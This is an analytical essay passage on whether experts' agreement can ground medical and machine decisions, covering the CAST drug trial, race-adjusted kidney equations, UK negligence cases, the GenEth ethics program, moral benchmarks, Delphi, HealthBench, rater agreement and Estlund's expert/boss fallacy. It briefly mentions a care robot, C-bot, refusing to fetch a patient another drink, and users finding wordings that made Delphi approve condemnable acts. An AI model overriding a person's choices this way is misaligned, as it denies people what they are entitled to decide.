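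The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that reasoning. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 27 centres began to enrol patients in June 1987 and planned to randomise 4,400. The patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, but few or no symptoms. Each first took one of three drugs, encainide, flecainide or moricizine, to see whether it suppressed the extra beats. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 people had entered this phase, and the drugs had worked in 1,727. Only those 1,727 went on to the main trial, where they received either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo, so the design favoured the drugs.

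In April 1989, researchers in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on these drugs (7.7%) had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%), according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gave the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The researchers kept testing a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped early because it also caused excess deaths. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, called the early results "especially surprising", and Echt and colleagues still could not explain the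 mechanism in 1991.

The doctors who prescribed these drugs could see on a recording that the extra beats had gone, but they could not see the harm. A doctor with 20 such patients would expect between one and two deaths in ten months with the drugs and about 0.7 without them, a difference too small to notice. Thousands of doctors could have compared notes without any of them having noticed a problem. Their agreement was not independent evidence either, since they all relied on the same plausible theory.

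This error was factual. Everyone wanted fewer deaths, and doctors were wrong about whether the drugs prevented them. Arguably it was also a moral fault to give risky drugs to so many people who felt well when nobody had tested the theory. But no way of weighing the trade-offs would have justified the practice, and once doctors had the trial's results, they did not need to settle any moral question to see that these patients should not take the drugs.

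### An equation that made kidneys look healthier

Doctors usually judge kidney function by estimating how fast the kidneys filter blood. They use an equation based on the blood level of creatinine, a waste product, and characteristics such as age and sex. In 1999, researchers added an adjustment for race. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), they based it on some studies with few Black patients and an old, false theory about creatinine levels. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* reports that the adjustment raised Black patients' estimated kidney function by 21.2% in one widely used equation and 15.9% in another.

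Laboratories came to print the equation's estimate automatically whenever a doctor ordered a creatinine test, according to *Diagnostic challenges of diabetic kidney disease*. A doctor could therefore rely on the race adjustment without deciding to use it.

The adjustment mattered most for people who needed a transplant. In the United States, a patient can start building up waiting time once the estimate falls to 20 millilitres per minute. Suppose a Black woman's estimate would be 18 without the race variable. With the 15.9% increase, the laboratory would report about 20.9, and her waiting time would not start. It could start only once her unadjusted estimate fell to about 17.3, or 16.5 with the other equation.

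In July 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force to reconsider the use of race in estimating kidney function. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* describes how the task force spent ten months comparing alternatives on six criteria, including accuracy against measured kidney function, the consequences for care, and patient-centredness. In 2021 it recommended that all American laboratories immediately adopt a new equation that omits race.

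OPTN, the network that sets transplant rules, then banned race-based estimates from July 2022. That December, its board unanimously approved *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, which took effect in January 2023 and required hospitals to look for patients who had lost waiting time. Under OPTN's *FAQs about eGFR waiting time modifications*, a hospital had to document that a Black patient's estimate had been above 20 with race in the equation and would have been 20 or less without it.

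By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received credit for extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026). The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no significant change among others. But fewer than a third of Black candidates got a credit, the Inquirer reports. Some of the rest had probably learned of their kidney disease only when their kidneys failed. Others may have qualified but missed out because their hospital lacked the resources to find laboratory results that were years old. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that, of 274 eligible patients at one centre, 109 received extra time, 104 did not have the required laboratory documents, and nine had died.

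This was partly a factual error, like the one about the heart drugs. Doctors had taken a difference between group averages, found in small studies, and applied it to every patient whom someone had recorded as Black. But the adjustment did have some basis in data. *The Glomerular Filtration Rate* notes that race improved the accuracy of the original equations. If laboratories had deleted the race variable and left the rest unchanged, they would have underestimated kidney function in Black adults more than before, according to a study cited in *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*. This is why researchers recalculated the whole equation.

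The new equation also makes errors, but they affect patients differently. *CYSTATIN C* explains that it tends to put kidney function slightly too high in people who are not Black and slightly too low in people who are. For the first group, the old equation was more accurate. An estimate that is too high can delay a transplant, while one that is too low can lead a doctor to diagnose kidney disease in someone who does not have it. Choosing between the equations therefore meant deciding which errors were worse, who should bear them, and whether doctors should sort patients by race at all. Accuracy studies could inform those decisions but not settle them. European laboratory specialists made a different choice, keeping the old equation without reporting separate values for Black patients.

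So the kidney error was both factual and moral. Better measurement can reduce the moral problem. Equations that combine creatinine with another blood marker, cystatin C, estimate kidney function more accurately and with less bias between racial groups, which leaves less harm to divide among patients. But the cystatin C test is relatively expensive and not available everywhere, and someone has to decide whether fairer estimates are worth the money.

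### What courts ask of a doctor who followed the profession

British courts have dealt with a related question for decades, usually after an injured patient or a bereaved family sued. The four cases below are about negligence, so the courts were deciding whether a doctor had taken reasonable care, not whether the treatment was the best one.

In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge held that a doctor is not negligent in diagnosis or treatment if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. A Scottish court had reached a similar position two years earlier, in *Hunter v Hanley*. The practice doesn't need the support of a consensus, or even a majority. If two groups of responsible doctors treat the same illness in opposite ways, the law protects both, although at most one may be right about which treatment works better.

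Since *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a court may reject the professional opinion if it is "incapable of withstanding logical analysis", though judges expect to do so only rarely. A judge can notice that experts have overlooked a risk or contradicted themselves, but logic alone would not have exposed the mistake about the heart drugs, because the reasoning behind them was coherent and only a clinical trial could show that it was wrong.

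*Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) ended the UK medical profession's power to decide which risks doctors must tell patients about. Nadine Montgomery was diabetic, small and expecting a large baby. For diabetic women, vaginal delivery carried a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck. Her doctor did not mention the risk because she thought Montgomery would then ask for a caesarean, and she believed it was "not in the maternal interests for women to have caesarean sections". The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and complications left him with severe disabilities.

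The Supreme Court held that the doctor could not defend her silence by showing that other responsible doctors would also have kept quiet. A doctor must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternative treatments. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The court departed from the House of Lords' earlier judgment in *Sidaway*, as Tan points out in *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments*. It reasoned that patients are entitled to decide which risks to run with their own health, and that the courts, not doctors, determine what rights patients have.

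This left open who decides which alternatives are reasonable. The UK Supreme Court settled that question in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a case where studies gave no answer. Neil McCulloch, 39, went into hospital in 2012 with chest pain and fluid around his heart. A cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, visited him on 3 April, after he had been readmitted. He told her he had no pain, and the diagnosis was uncertain. She did not suggest an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen. He went home on 6 April and died the next day, when fluid compressed his heart.

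McCulloch's family argued that his doctor should have told him about the drugs. One expert witness said doctors usually prescribe them even to patients without pain, because reducing the inflammation would shrink the build-up of fluid. Another said they would have no clear benefit for a patient without pain, and that McCulloch's stomach problems were a reason to avoid them. The trial judge found no study showing that the drugs prevent such a build-up or keep it from getting worse. He concluded that neither expert's view was unreasonable or illogical.

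The Supreme Court ruled against the family, holding that the *Bolam* test determines which treatments are reasonable alternatives. Its example was an illness with ten possible treatments, each of which some responsible doctors would consider. If a doctor judges that only four are reasonable for this patient, and a responsible body of opinion supports her, she must discuss those four but may leave out the other six. She may not discuss only the one she prefers. The court thought that any other rule would make doctors present options they considered unsuitable, overwhelm patients with information, and leave doctors guessing what a judge might later decide.

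The family's lawyer objected that this "hollows out" the patient's right to choose. The court disagreed, but the objection has some force. A doctor might not mention a treatment because it would not work for this patient, which is a factual judgment and hers to make. She might also not mention it because she thinks its side effects outweigh its benefit, and the patient might disagree. If a doctor thinks it is never reasonable to leave any pain untreated, and enough colleagues agree, a dying patient may not hear about the lower dose of painkiller that would let her talk to her children.

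The court pointed out that in *Montgomery* no responsible body of opinion had denied that a caesarean was a reasonable alternative. If one had, the doctor might have had no duty to offer the operation. She would still have had to mention the 9–10% risk, and a woman who knew about it could have asked about alternatives. *Montgomery* therefore still limits what the profession can keep from a patient.

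### Which safeguards survive automation?

Medicine and the courts give a lot of weight to professional norms that nobody has proved correct. This is fairly safe when the profession can revise a norm, a particular person answers for applying it, and patients decide for themselves how much risk or pain to accept. Automation affects each of these safeguards differently.

Software can make rules easier to revise. Once the task force had chosen a new kidney equation, each laboratory could correct every later result by changing one formula, and nobody had to persuade thousands of doctors individually. A designer could also keep better records than the hospitals that had to search for old laboratory results, which would make it easier to find and compensate people harmed by a bad rule.

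But someone has to discover that the rule is bad. When doctors treat similar patients differently, researchers can compare the results, and a machine that treats everyone alike removes those differences. CAST worked because half the patients did not get the accepted treatment. Designers can preserve such comparisons by testing a rule before applying it everywhere, but only if there is an outcome to measure. The defibrillator's shocks near death have no such outcome, and people are more likely to revise that norm because patients or families complain. Designers also can't rely on the guideline writers to tell them when advice is out of date. Gomes and colleagues gave the cardiology guidelines an average score of 1.6 out of 7 for their updating procedures.

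Answerability is harder to keep. Dr Labinjoh could explain to a court why she had not offered the drugs to this patient on that day, and experts could say whether her reasons made sense. Suppose hospital software had read McCulloch's records and left the drugs off a list of options. Its designers could explain why they had chosen the rule, but they would never have examined him, and his doctor might not have known that a rule had removed anything. Doctors who used the kidney equation similarly read a number that already contained the race adjustment. With a written rule, someone can at least check afterwards which facts led to the result, but if the software imitates past decisions, there may be no reasons to which a court could apply the *Bolitho* test.

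A hospital can restore some accountability by naming a person who must approve each decision and giving that person time to disagree. This would have worked in McCulloch's case, where the doctors had days to decide. A defibrillator delivers its shock too quickly for anyone to approve it, so anyone accountable for it has to act earlier, when someone sets the device.

Automation also removes a protection that *Bolam* allows almost by accident. Because the law tolerates more than one responsible practice, a patient who dislikes one doctor's approach may find another doctor who works differently. If every hospital buys the same system, its designers choose one practice for everyone, including patients whom a second opinion would have helped.

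When a machine takes over a decision, patients' values are the easiest consideration to lose. A doctor who follows a weak recommendation is supposed to talk to the patient, because a minority of informed patients would refuse. Software that carries out the recommendation without asking in effect treats it as a strong one. If 80% of informed patients would accept a treatment and a machine gives it to 1,000 people without asking, about 200 of them get a treatment they would have refused.

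A form could collect some of these preferences in advance, but under *Montgomery* the doctor must also consider what this particular patient would find significant, and may learn it only by talking to her. A patient with a defibrillator might not think to mention that she hopes to live until her granddaughter's wedding unless someone explains what switching off the shocks would mean. The device can apply her answer years later, so this safeguard can work even when a decision takes seconds. For that, a doctor has to have the conversation, and someone has to ask her again when she becomes ill enough to change her mind.

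## Can a machine be built on what experts agree about?

A doctor who follows a guideline can still notice when a patient doesn't fit it, but a machine needs a rule that already covers that patient. Experts who agree about particular patients often cannot state the rule behind their agreement. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, proposed using a computer program to work out a rule that fits ethicists' decisions in individual cases on which they agree.

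Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe a program built on what experts agree about in *GenEth*. Its theory comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several duties, such as avoiding harm and keeping promises, and that any of them can give way to a stronger duty in a particular situation. Anderson and Anderson (2015) point out in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* that Ross's defenders never gave a principle for telling which duty is stronger. Ross's defenders thought the answer was intuitively obvious in particular cases, and GenEth uses those intuitions as data.

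### From agreed cases to a rule

An earlier paper, Anderson and Anderson's *GENETH*, uses the example of a system that reminds patients to take their medication. When a patient refuses a dose, the system can either notify an overseer, presumably a nurse or doctor, or leave the patient alone.

An ethicist describes each case by the duties at stake and scores how far each action satisfies or violates them. If missing the dose would harm the patient, notifying the overseer scores +1 on the duty to minimise harm and −1 on the duty to respect the patient's autonomy. Not notifying scores −1 and +1. The program learns only from the differences between the first pair of scores and the second, which here are +2 for harm and −2 for autonomy.

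| What the dose would do for the patient who refuses it | Right action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm | Notify | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Bring a small benefit | Do not notify | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Bring a considerable benefit | Notify | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Each number is how much better or worse notifying does on a duty. At first the ethicist gave the last two cases the same scores, although the right actions were opposite. GenEth detects such contradictions and prompts the ethicist to change a verdict or find a difference between the cases. The ethicist widened the scale for benefit, so that a considerable benefit could count for more than a small one.

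GenEth finds the rule with inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that builds logical rules from positive and negative examples. Every agreed case supplies one of each, because if notifying is preferable to not notifying, the reverse is false. The program starts with a rule under which every action counts as preferable to every other. It then raises the minimum scores until the rule no longer covers any negative examples. If this also excludes a positive example, the program adds an alternative condition that covers it.

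After these three cases, one action is preferable to another if it meets any of the following conditions:

- It does better on avoiding harm by at least 1.
- It does better on benefit by at least 3.
- It does worse by no more than 1 on harm, 3 on benefit and 1 on autonomy.

The machine can now apply the rule to a case that no ethicist has considered. Suppose a patient refuses a drug that would prevent harm and also make her slightly more comfortable. Notifying the overseer scores better by 2 on both harm and benefit and worse by 2 on autonomy, so it meets the first condition. Not notifying meets none of the conditions, so the machine notifies the overseer.

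New cases can also reveal a duty that the ethicist left out. In one case, the drug would bring only a small benefit and the patient does not respond to the reminder at all. The ethicist thought the overseer should know, but this case had the same scores as one in which the system should leave the patient alone. Adding a duty to maximise interaction resolved the contradiction.

With GenEth, the ethicist has to say why two similar cases differ, and anyone can trace a decision to the condition that produced it and to the cases behind that condition. A model that imitates doctors' past decisions provides no such explanation or way to trace its decisions.

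But an ethicist can make almost any two verdicts consistent by adding a duty or extending a scale. In the example, the ethicist gave the considerable benefit a higher score only after deciding that it should outweigh the patient's refusal. And when a new patient refuses a drug, someone still has to judge whether relief from her symptoms is a small benefit or a considerable one. That judgment determines whether the machine reports her, so whoever scores the benefit makes much of the moral decision.

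### How often did other ethicists agree?

Anderson and Anderson evaluated GenEth with an "Ethical Turing Test," in which ethicists and the machine answer the same questions and the machine passes if enough of its answers match theirs. The test had 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a treatment that a patient has refused, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists took it, and Anderson and Anderson report that 123 of the ethicists' 140 answers, or about 88%, matched the machine's.

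That figure makes the machine look better than it should. About 60% of the questions were cases that GenEth had learned from. One of the five ethicists also worked on the project and agreed with the machine every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%, and the lowest rate among them was 75%.

Anderson and Anderson infer a consensus because a majority of the five ethicists sided with the machine in every dilemma, but their own figures are evidence against one. The ethicists gave 17 dissenting answers across 11 questions, with never more than two on the same question, so six questions had two dissenters and five had one. Since the project's ethicist never dissented, the four outside ethicists split evenly on the six questions with two dissenters, which made up more than a fifth of the test.

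The result therefore depends heavily on which ethicists are chosen. If the project's ethicist had been replaced by someone who shared the dissenters' views, the majority would have disagreed with the machine's answers to all six questions. Designers who want a machine to pass can recruit ethicists with the same training as those who supplied the cases, and they may do this unintentionally by asking colleagues.

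The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who has refused treatment. Anderson and Anderson had developed their method on this dilemma years before. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Anderson describes it as one "where the ethics is clear". Their program learned to challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if the refusal would lead to any harm or to the loss of a great benefit. Many ethicists would probably accept that general rule, but they might still disagree about whether a frightened patient's refusal is fully autonomous.

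### Do people agree more about machines?

Anderson and Anderson claim that we are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how people should treat one another. They offer little argument for this, but one can be made. People disagree about how much a nurse may put her own health or family before her patients. A robot has no family and no comparable interests to protect, so ethicists don't have to settle that dispute to decide how it should behave.

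The test results partly support the claim, since the most disputed dilemma concerned a human health worker and most of the others concerned machines. But the dilemmas also differed in subject. A more informative test would give ethicists the same dilemma twice, once with a nurse and once with a robot, and compare how much they agree.

The claim is less plausible when a machine has to treat one person well at another's expense. A self-driving car approaching the tunnel has no interests of its own, but Sarah and the child do, and their interests conflict just as much as if Sarah were driving.

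### What if the ethicists disagree?

Anderson and Anderson argued in 2014 that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree about what is right. In 2015 they applied the same rule where there is no consensus "at present", which leaves room for one to emerge. They also think GenEth can help ethicists find the source of a disagreement, because its format shows whether the ethicists differ over which duties are involved, how far an action violates them, or how much each duty counts.

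This position is much more cautious than "build the machine on expert opinion". It would exclude the six questions on which the outside ethicists split evenly. It would probably also exclude most disputes about a trade-off weight, unless the ethicists' weights all favour the same option.

The rule is hard to follow when a machine cannot avoid deciding. If ethicists disagree about whether a dying patient's defibrillator should keep giving shocks, leaving the shocks on still follows one side's view. The designer can prevent the device from changing its own setting, but someone still has to choose the initial setting.

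Susan and Michael Anderson had long held that machines should not act autonomously where life-and-death decisions arise, partly because even ethicists disagree about how to weigh the relevant factors. In the 2021 interview, Susan Anderson makes an exception for driverless cars. She argues that everyone agrees causing the least harm is a central concern, and that replacing human drivers would reduce deaths. The public might accept driverless cars if a majority could decide how the cars respond when someone is bound to die.

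If she is right about the deaths, that is a good reason to allow the cars, because fewer deaths is close to an agreed standard. But that standard doesn't settle whether a car should be designed to save its passenger or a child. She relies on the majority for that decision, and ethicists lose the role they had in GenEth, though they may later persuade the majority to change its mind.

She also argues that humans would still be making the life-and-death decisions, because they would have written the cars' rules. But people write the rules for every programmed machine, so if that is enough, the old restriction never excluded any such machine.

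### From easy cases to disputed ones

The medication example shows why agreement on easy cases may not extend to harder ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose people weigh the duties by multiplying each score by a fixed weight, which is 1 for autonomy and *b* for benefit. (Anderson and Anderson say they proved in earlier work that fixed weights cannot capture every relation between duties, which is one reason they use logical conditions instead.)

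Leaving the patient alone is right in the small-benefit case if 2*b* is less than 2, and notifying is right in the considerable-benefit case if 4*b* is more than 2. So everyone whose *b* is between 0.5 and 1 will agree about both cases. In a case with a benefit in between, notifying does better by 3. Someone whose *b* is 0.6 values that benefit at 1.8 and autonomy at 2, and would leave the patient alone. Someone whose *b* is 0.9 values the benefit at 2.7 and would notify the overseer. The two agreed on every case the program learned from, and neither has misapplied their own values.

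GenEth's rule doesn't resolve their disagreement. Notifying meets the second condition because it does better on benefit by 3, and not notifying meets the third because it does worse on benefit by only 3. Each action therefore counts as preferable to the other, which a designer could at best treat as a tie. This can't happen with the original scores, because the two actions' scores were always mirror images, so the difference in benefit was always even. But Anderson and Anderson planned to drop that symmetry, and one of their later driving cases lacks it.

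More cases would narrow the gap if ethicists agreed about them. But ethicists are least likely to agree about the cases nearest the boundary, so the method lacks data where the machine most needs it.

GenEth also cannot represent a hard case. Its principles are supposed to sort actions into ranks, and equally preferable actions share a rank. If two options are on a par, a slightly improved version of one may still be neither better nor worse than the other. Putting all three in the same rank would mean that the improvement made no difference, and ranking the improved option higher would mean that it was better than the other one. An ethicist who thinks neither option is better has to leave the case out or enter a verdict she doesn't believe.

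Michael Anderson thinks a machine can choose either action when duties are almost evenly matched and time runs out. This is sensible for a robot deciding whether to recharge or look for another task. It is harder to accept when the decision is about a dying patient who could have given her own view months earlier.

Some gaps come from missing cases rather than moral disagreement. From six cases of assisted driving, GenEth derived a rule for when a car should take control from its driver. One condition makes an action preferable if it does better at staying in the lane, and another if it does better at preventing harm to people. A driver might swerve out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian when the automatic control would steer the car back. Taking control then meets the first condition and leaving the driver alone meets the second, so again each counts as preferable to the other. No ethicist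 would hesitate over this case, but nobody had entered it. Anderson and Anderson say that their principle comes from relatively few cases and doesn't cover everything such a car might meet. Adding this case would correct the error, but someone has to think of it first.

### Does a moral test need a right answer?

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, raise a more basic objection to tests of this kind, arguing that nobody can build a benchmark for whether an AI system is ethical. A benchmark is a dataset with a way of scoring a system's performance on it.

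Scoring an answer as right requires a correct answer to compare it with, called a ground truth. Researchers who benchmark ethics therefore assume that moral claims can be true, that some of them are, and that we can find out which. Philosophers dispute all three assumptions. Some think that moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false. Error theorists think that moral claims are meant to state facts but are all false, because there are no moral facts. LaCroix and Luccioni object to researchers who take a side in this dispute without noticing, though they do not say which side is right.

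Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A researcher could score a car by how closely its choices match the average player's, but the score would measure agreement with public opinion. If people say they would spare the passenger, that doesn't show that a car ought to. LaCroix has also argued that testing machines on moral dilemmas is a mistake in principle, because philosophers design dilemmas to expose conflicts between theories, not to have right answers.

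The Ethical Turing Test has the same structure but uses ethicists instead of the public. A score of 88% shows how well the machine predicts the answers of five ethicists. Anderson and Anderson would reply that ethicists' answers are better evidence of what is right than a crowd's, and Michael Anderson insists in the interview that ethics has experts like any academic discipline. Their reply depends on whether moral expertise extends to verdicts on cases, and the boxcar experiments gave little reason to think it does.

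"Impossible" still seems too strong. A spelling test can measure whether pupils follow a dictionary without assuming that its spellings are true in some deeper sense. A moral benchmark could likewise measure whether a machine follows a standard that somebody has adopted and published. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend something close to this. They suggest that researchers talk about values instead of ethics, because that makes people ask whose values a system follows. The published version, LaCroix (2025), *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, keeps the recommendation. On this view, the Ethical Turing Test is a good test of whether a machine follows the values of a few ethicists, but it doesn't establish why anyone else should have to live with those values.

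They add that even if there are moral facts, a machine will eventually meet situations that its designers never put in the data, of which the pedestrian and the lane are a small example. But factual benchmarks have this problem too, and doctors reasonably prescribe drugs that nobody has tested on every kind of patient. The problem is more a reason to test widely and watch for failures after release than a reason to think that no test could be informative.

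### Delphi and the judgments of ordinary people

In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried almost the opposite approach, training a language model called Delphi on a very large collection of ordinary people's judgments about everyday situations. Visitors to its website could describe almost any act in a sentence and get a short verdict, such as that the act was rude or fine. They soon found wordings that produced approving verdicts on acts almost everyone would condemn.

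Delphi could respond to nearly any sentence, while GenEth needs a person to identify the duties and score them. But Delphi had no list of conditions that a critic could inspect. When it gave a shocking answer, nobody could easily tell whether the people behind the data held that view or the model had generalised badly from sensible judgments. Michael Anderson had made a similar complaint earlier that year about systems that learn opaquely from unvetted data. He also thought deep learning had little to offer ethics, because it needs a lot of data and ethics has little. Delphi's makers showed that researchers could collect moral judgments in bulk, provided they didn't insist on experts or on unanimity.

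### Clinicians who grade chatbots

AI companies now often have experts write the standards for grading language models. For HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, physicians wrote criteria for good replies in realistic conversations about health and decided how many points each criterion was worth. A language model then checks which criteria a reply meets and adds up the points.

The criteria are more specific than a general instruction to be helpful, and other doctors can read and criticise them. But the points assigned to each criterion are weights in a trade-off. For a reply to someone with mild chest pain, one criterion might reward urging the person to go to hospital, and another might penalise causing needless alarm. The physician who sets the points for each has taken a position on how many false alarms are as bad as a missed heart attack. A model trained to score well would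 apply that position to everyone who asks.

In October 2025, OpenAI described work with mental health clinicians on sensitive conversations, including ones about psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence on a chatbot. The clinicians helped define good responses and rated replies from different models. This work involves both factual judgments, such as whether a reply is likely to reinforce a delusion, and moral ones. For example, a person may want to talk about suicidal thoughts without hearing about a crisis line again, and clinicians can reasonably disagree about when to respect that.

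OpenAI acknowledged that the clinicians sometimes disagreed, and it reported their agreement as a percentage. A percentage on its own can be very misleading.

### How much agreement is due to chance?

Two people who both approve of most replies will often agree even if neither can tell a good reply from a bad one. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure, now called Cohen's kappa, that allows for this:

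kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater says yes. If both say yes half the time, they will agree by chance in 50% of cases. If both say yes 85% of the time, they will by chance both say yes in 72.25% of cases and both say no in 2.25%, so chance agreement is 74.5%.

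The table shows two invented pairs of clinicians who each rate 200 replies. Both pairs agree 75% of the time.

| | Each accepts half the replies | Each accepts 85% of the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 75 | 145 |
| Both reject | 75 | 5 |
| One accepts and one rejects | 50 | 50 |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 74.5% |
| Kappa | 0.5 | 0.02 |

In the pair on the right, the first clinician rejects 30 replies, and the second rejects 5 of those 30. If the second had rejected replies at random, the expected overlap would have been 4.5. The two agree that most replies are acceptable, but they barely agree on which ones are unacceptable. The designer of a chatbot that talks to suicidal people most needs to know which replies clinicians reject.

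Kappa can be low even when the clinicians are careful. If nearly all the replies are good, the clinicians have few bad ones to agree on, and disagreement about a couple of borderline cases can bring kappa close to zero. The designer can ask them to rate a sample with more bad replies, and should publish how often each clinician said yes.

The same correction applies to the Ethical Turing Test. If each question had two possible answers, and the machine and the outside ethicists both chose each answer about half the time, their 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70, which is respectable. Kappa would be lower if one answer was right much more often than the other.

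Like a unanimous vote, a high kappa doesn't show that the raters are right, since they may all have learned the same mistake.

### What a majority label hides

Developers often reduce several ratings to one label by taking the majority. Suppose five clinicians rate 100 replies and split 4 to 1 on every one. If they take turns dissenting, so that each is alone on 20 replies, the disagreement looks like ordinary inconsistency, and taking the majority is a good way to remove it. But the same clinician might instead dissent all 100 times. The majority labels could be identical in both cases, and the average agreement between pairs of clinicians is 60% in both, so only the individual ratings show the difference.

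If one of five clinicians always disagrees with the others, she may have misunderstood the instructions. She may also be the only one who has worked on a crisis line, or the only one who thinks adults should be allowed to discuss suicide without anyone intervening. The majority labels leave out her view, so a model trained on them won't learn it, and testing the model against the same labels won't reveal the omission.

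The simplest remedy is to keep the proportion of experts who gave each answer. A model can then learn that 80% of clinicians would accept a reply, rather than that the reply is acceptable. This shows what share of clinicians disagreed, but not which ones.

Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues at Stanford proposed in 2022, also preserves disagreement among raters. The model learns to predict how each rater would label a new example. The designer then specifies a jury, for instance twelve people with a certain mix of backgrounds. The system draws many such juries from the raters, predicts their votes and combines the results into a decision.

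Suppose the model predicts that 80% of psychiatrists would accept a reply, but only 30% of people who have been suicidal would. A jury of ten psychiatrists and two people who have been suicidal would give the reply 8.6 votes out of twelve on average, so it would usually pass. With four psychiatrists and eight people who have been suicidal, the average falls to 5.6 and the reply would usually fail. Neither group's views change, so the designer's choice of jury decides the outcome.

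Majority labels involve the same choice, but it is made when someone recruits the raters, which few people ever see. Jury learning makes the choice visible, so people subject to the decisions can object to the mix of jurors, but it doesn't determine which mix is right. The jurors' votes are also only predicted, so jurors can't hear one another's reasons or change their minds, as members of a guideline panel sometimes do.

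A designer can also use predicted disagreement to decide when the machine should act, which is closer to what Anderson and Anderson wanted. The machine acts when almost all the experts are predicted to agree, and otherwise passes the decision to a person. This works for a medication reminder because a nurse can usually take a few minutes to consider a refusal. With a defibrillator, the designer would have to look for the disagreement before anyone sets the device.

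## Does being right give experts the right to decide for others?

Suppose the designer of a defibrillator looks for disagreement among cardiologists and ethicists, but everyone she asks thinks the shocks should stop once a patient has about a week to live. Suppose also that they are right. Someone could still ask whether the experts may make that decision for a patient who wants to keep the shocks.

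### Knowing better and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to conclude that people have a right to rule because they know best what to do. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The fallacy is easy to miss in medicine because patients usually do what doctors recommend. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) points out that it makes sense to defer to a doctor, but that the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

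Estlund breaks the case for rule by experts into three claims: that some political decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produced them; that some people know better than others which decisions those are; and that their knowledge entitles them to rule. Many democrats deny one of the first two claims. Estlund accepts both, since nearly everyone thinks that some people have terrible political judgment, but he rejects the third.

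In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund tests the claim that whoever knows best may rule. If it were right, we could settle whether Catholics may rule by finding out whether Catholicism is true. Few non-Catholics would accept this, and the argument is no better when it is made for economists.

Estlund proposes instead that nobody may coerce others without a justification that all "qualified" points of view could accept. He doesn't fully define "qualified", but it excludes crazy and vicious views and includes many mistaken ones. If every objection counted, a racist could defeat the justification for a law protecting black people's right to vote. If only true objections counted, a pope who really knew God's will could coerce atheists for Catholic reasons.

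Estlund applies the requirement only to violence, incarceration and threats of them. It clearly covers the use of a risk score to keep someone in jail, and it could plausibly cover a device that gives painful shocks to a patient who has refused them. But C-bot, the care robot that refused to fetch Mia another drink, didn't attack her or lock her up, so her complaint needs a different basis.

### A panel whose expertise is in dispute

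Suppose a hospital asks ethicists and cardiologists to decide how much pain is worth an extra week of life, and programs its devices to follow their answer. A patient could object much as Estlund did to John Stuart Mill, who wanted to give educated people extra votes.

Estlund grants that a good education helps people to govern well. But educated people may also share something that makes them govern badly. For example, the people who seek education might be more racist than average, and this might outweigh what they learn. A defender of Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes could limit those votes to a sample of graduates with the right balance of race, class and gender, and could correct for religion too if someone raised it. But the graduates might still share a bias that nobody can measure, or that nobody has thought of. Estlund thinks it is reasonable to worry about this,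 given how often privileged groups have claimed to be fitter to rule.

A devout patient could say the same about the hospital's panel. She might accept that its members reason carefully, but suspect that people who become ethicists are less religious than most, or have rarely depended on others for care, and that this affects how they weigh pain against life. If the hospital adds clergy and disabled people, she could reasonably suspect some other bias. The hospital can't reassure her with a record of correct moral verdicts, because nobody has one. Doubts about facts are much easier to answer. If she questions the cardiologists' figures for how often the devices fire, they can show her the recordings.

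Adding nurses and patients may still improve the panel's decisions, even if they are not better judges than the ethicists. Estlund takes from Aristotle the point that a larger group can decide better than the few wisest people, even if its average member is less wise. But Estlund's doubt also applies to anyone who wants to put patients in charge because suffering has given them special insight. The same suffering might distort their judgment in other ways, though he is less sure of the argument in this case.

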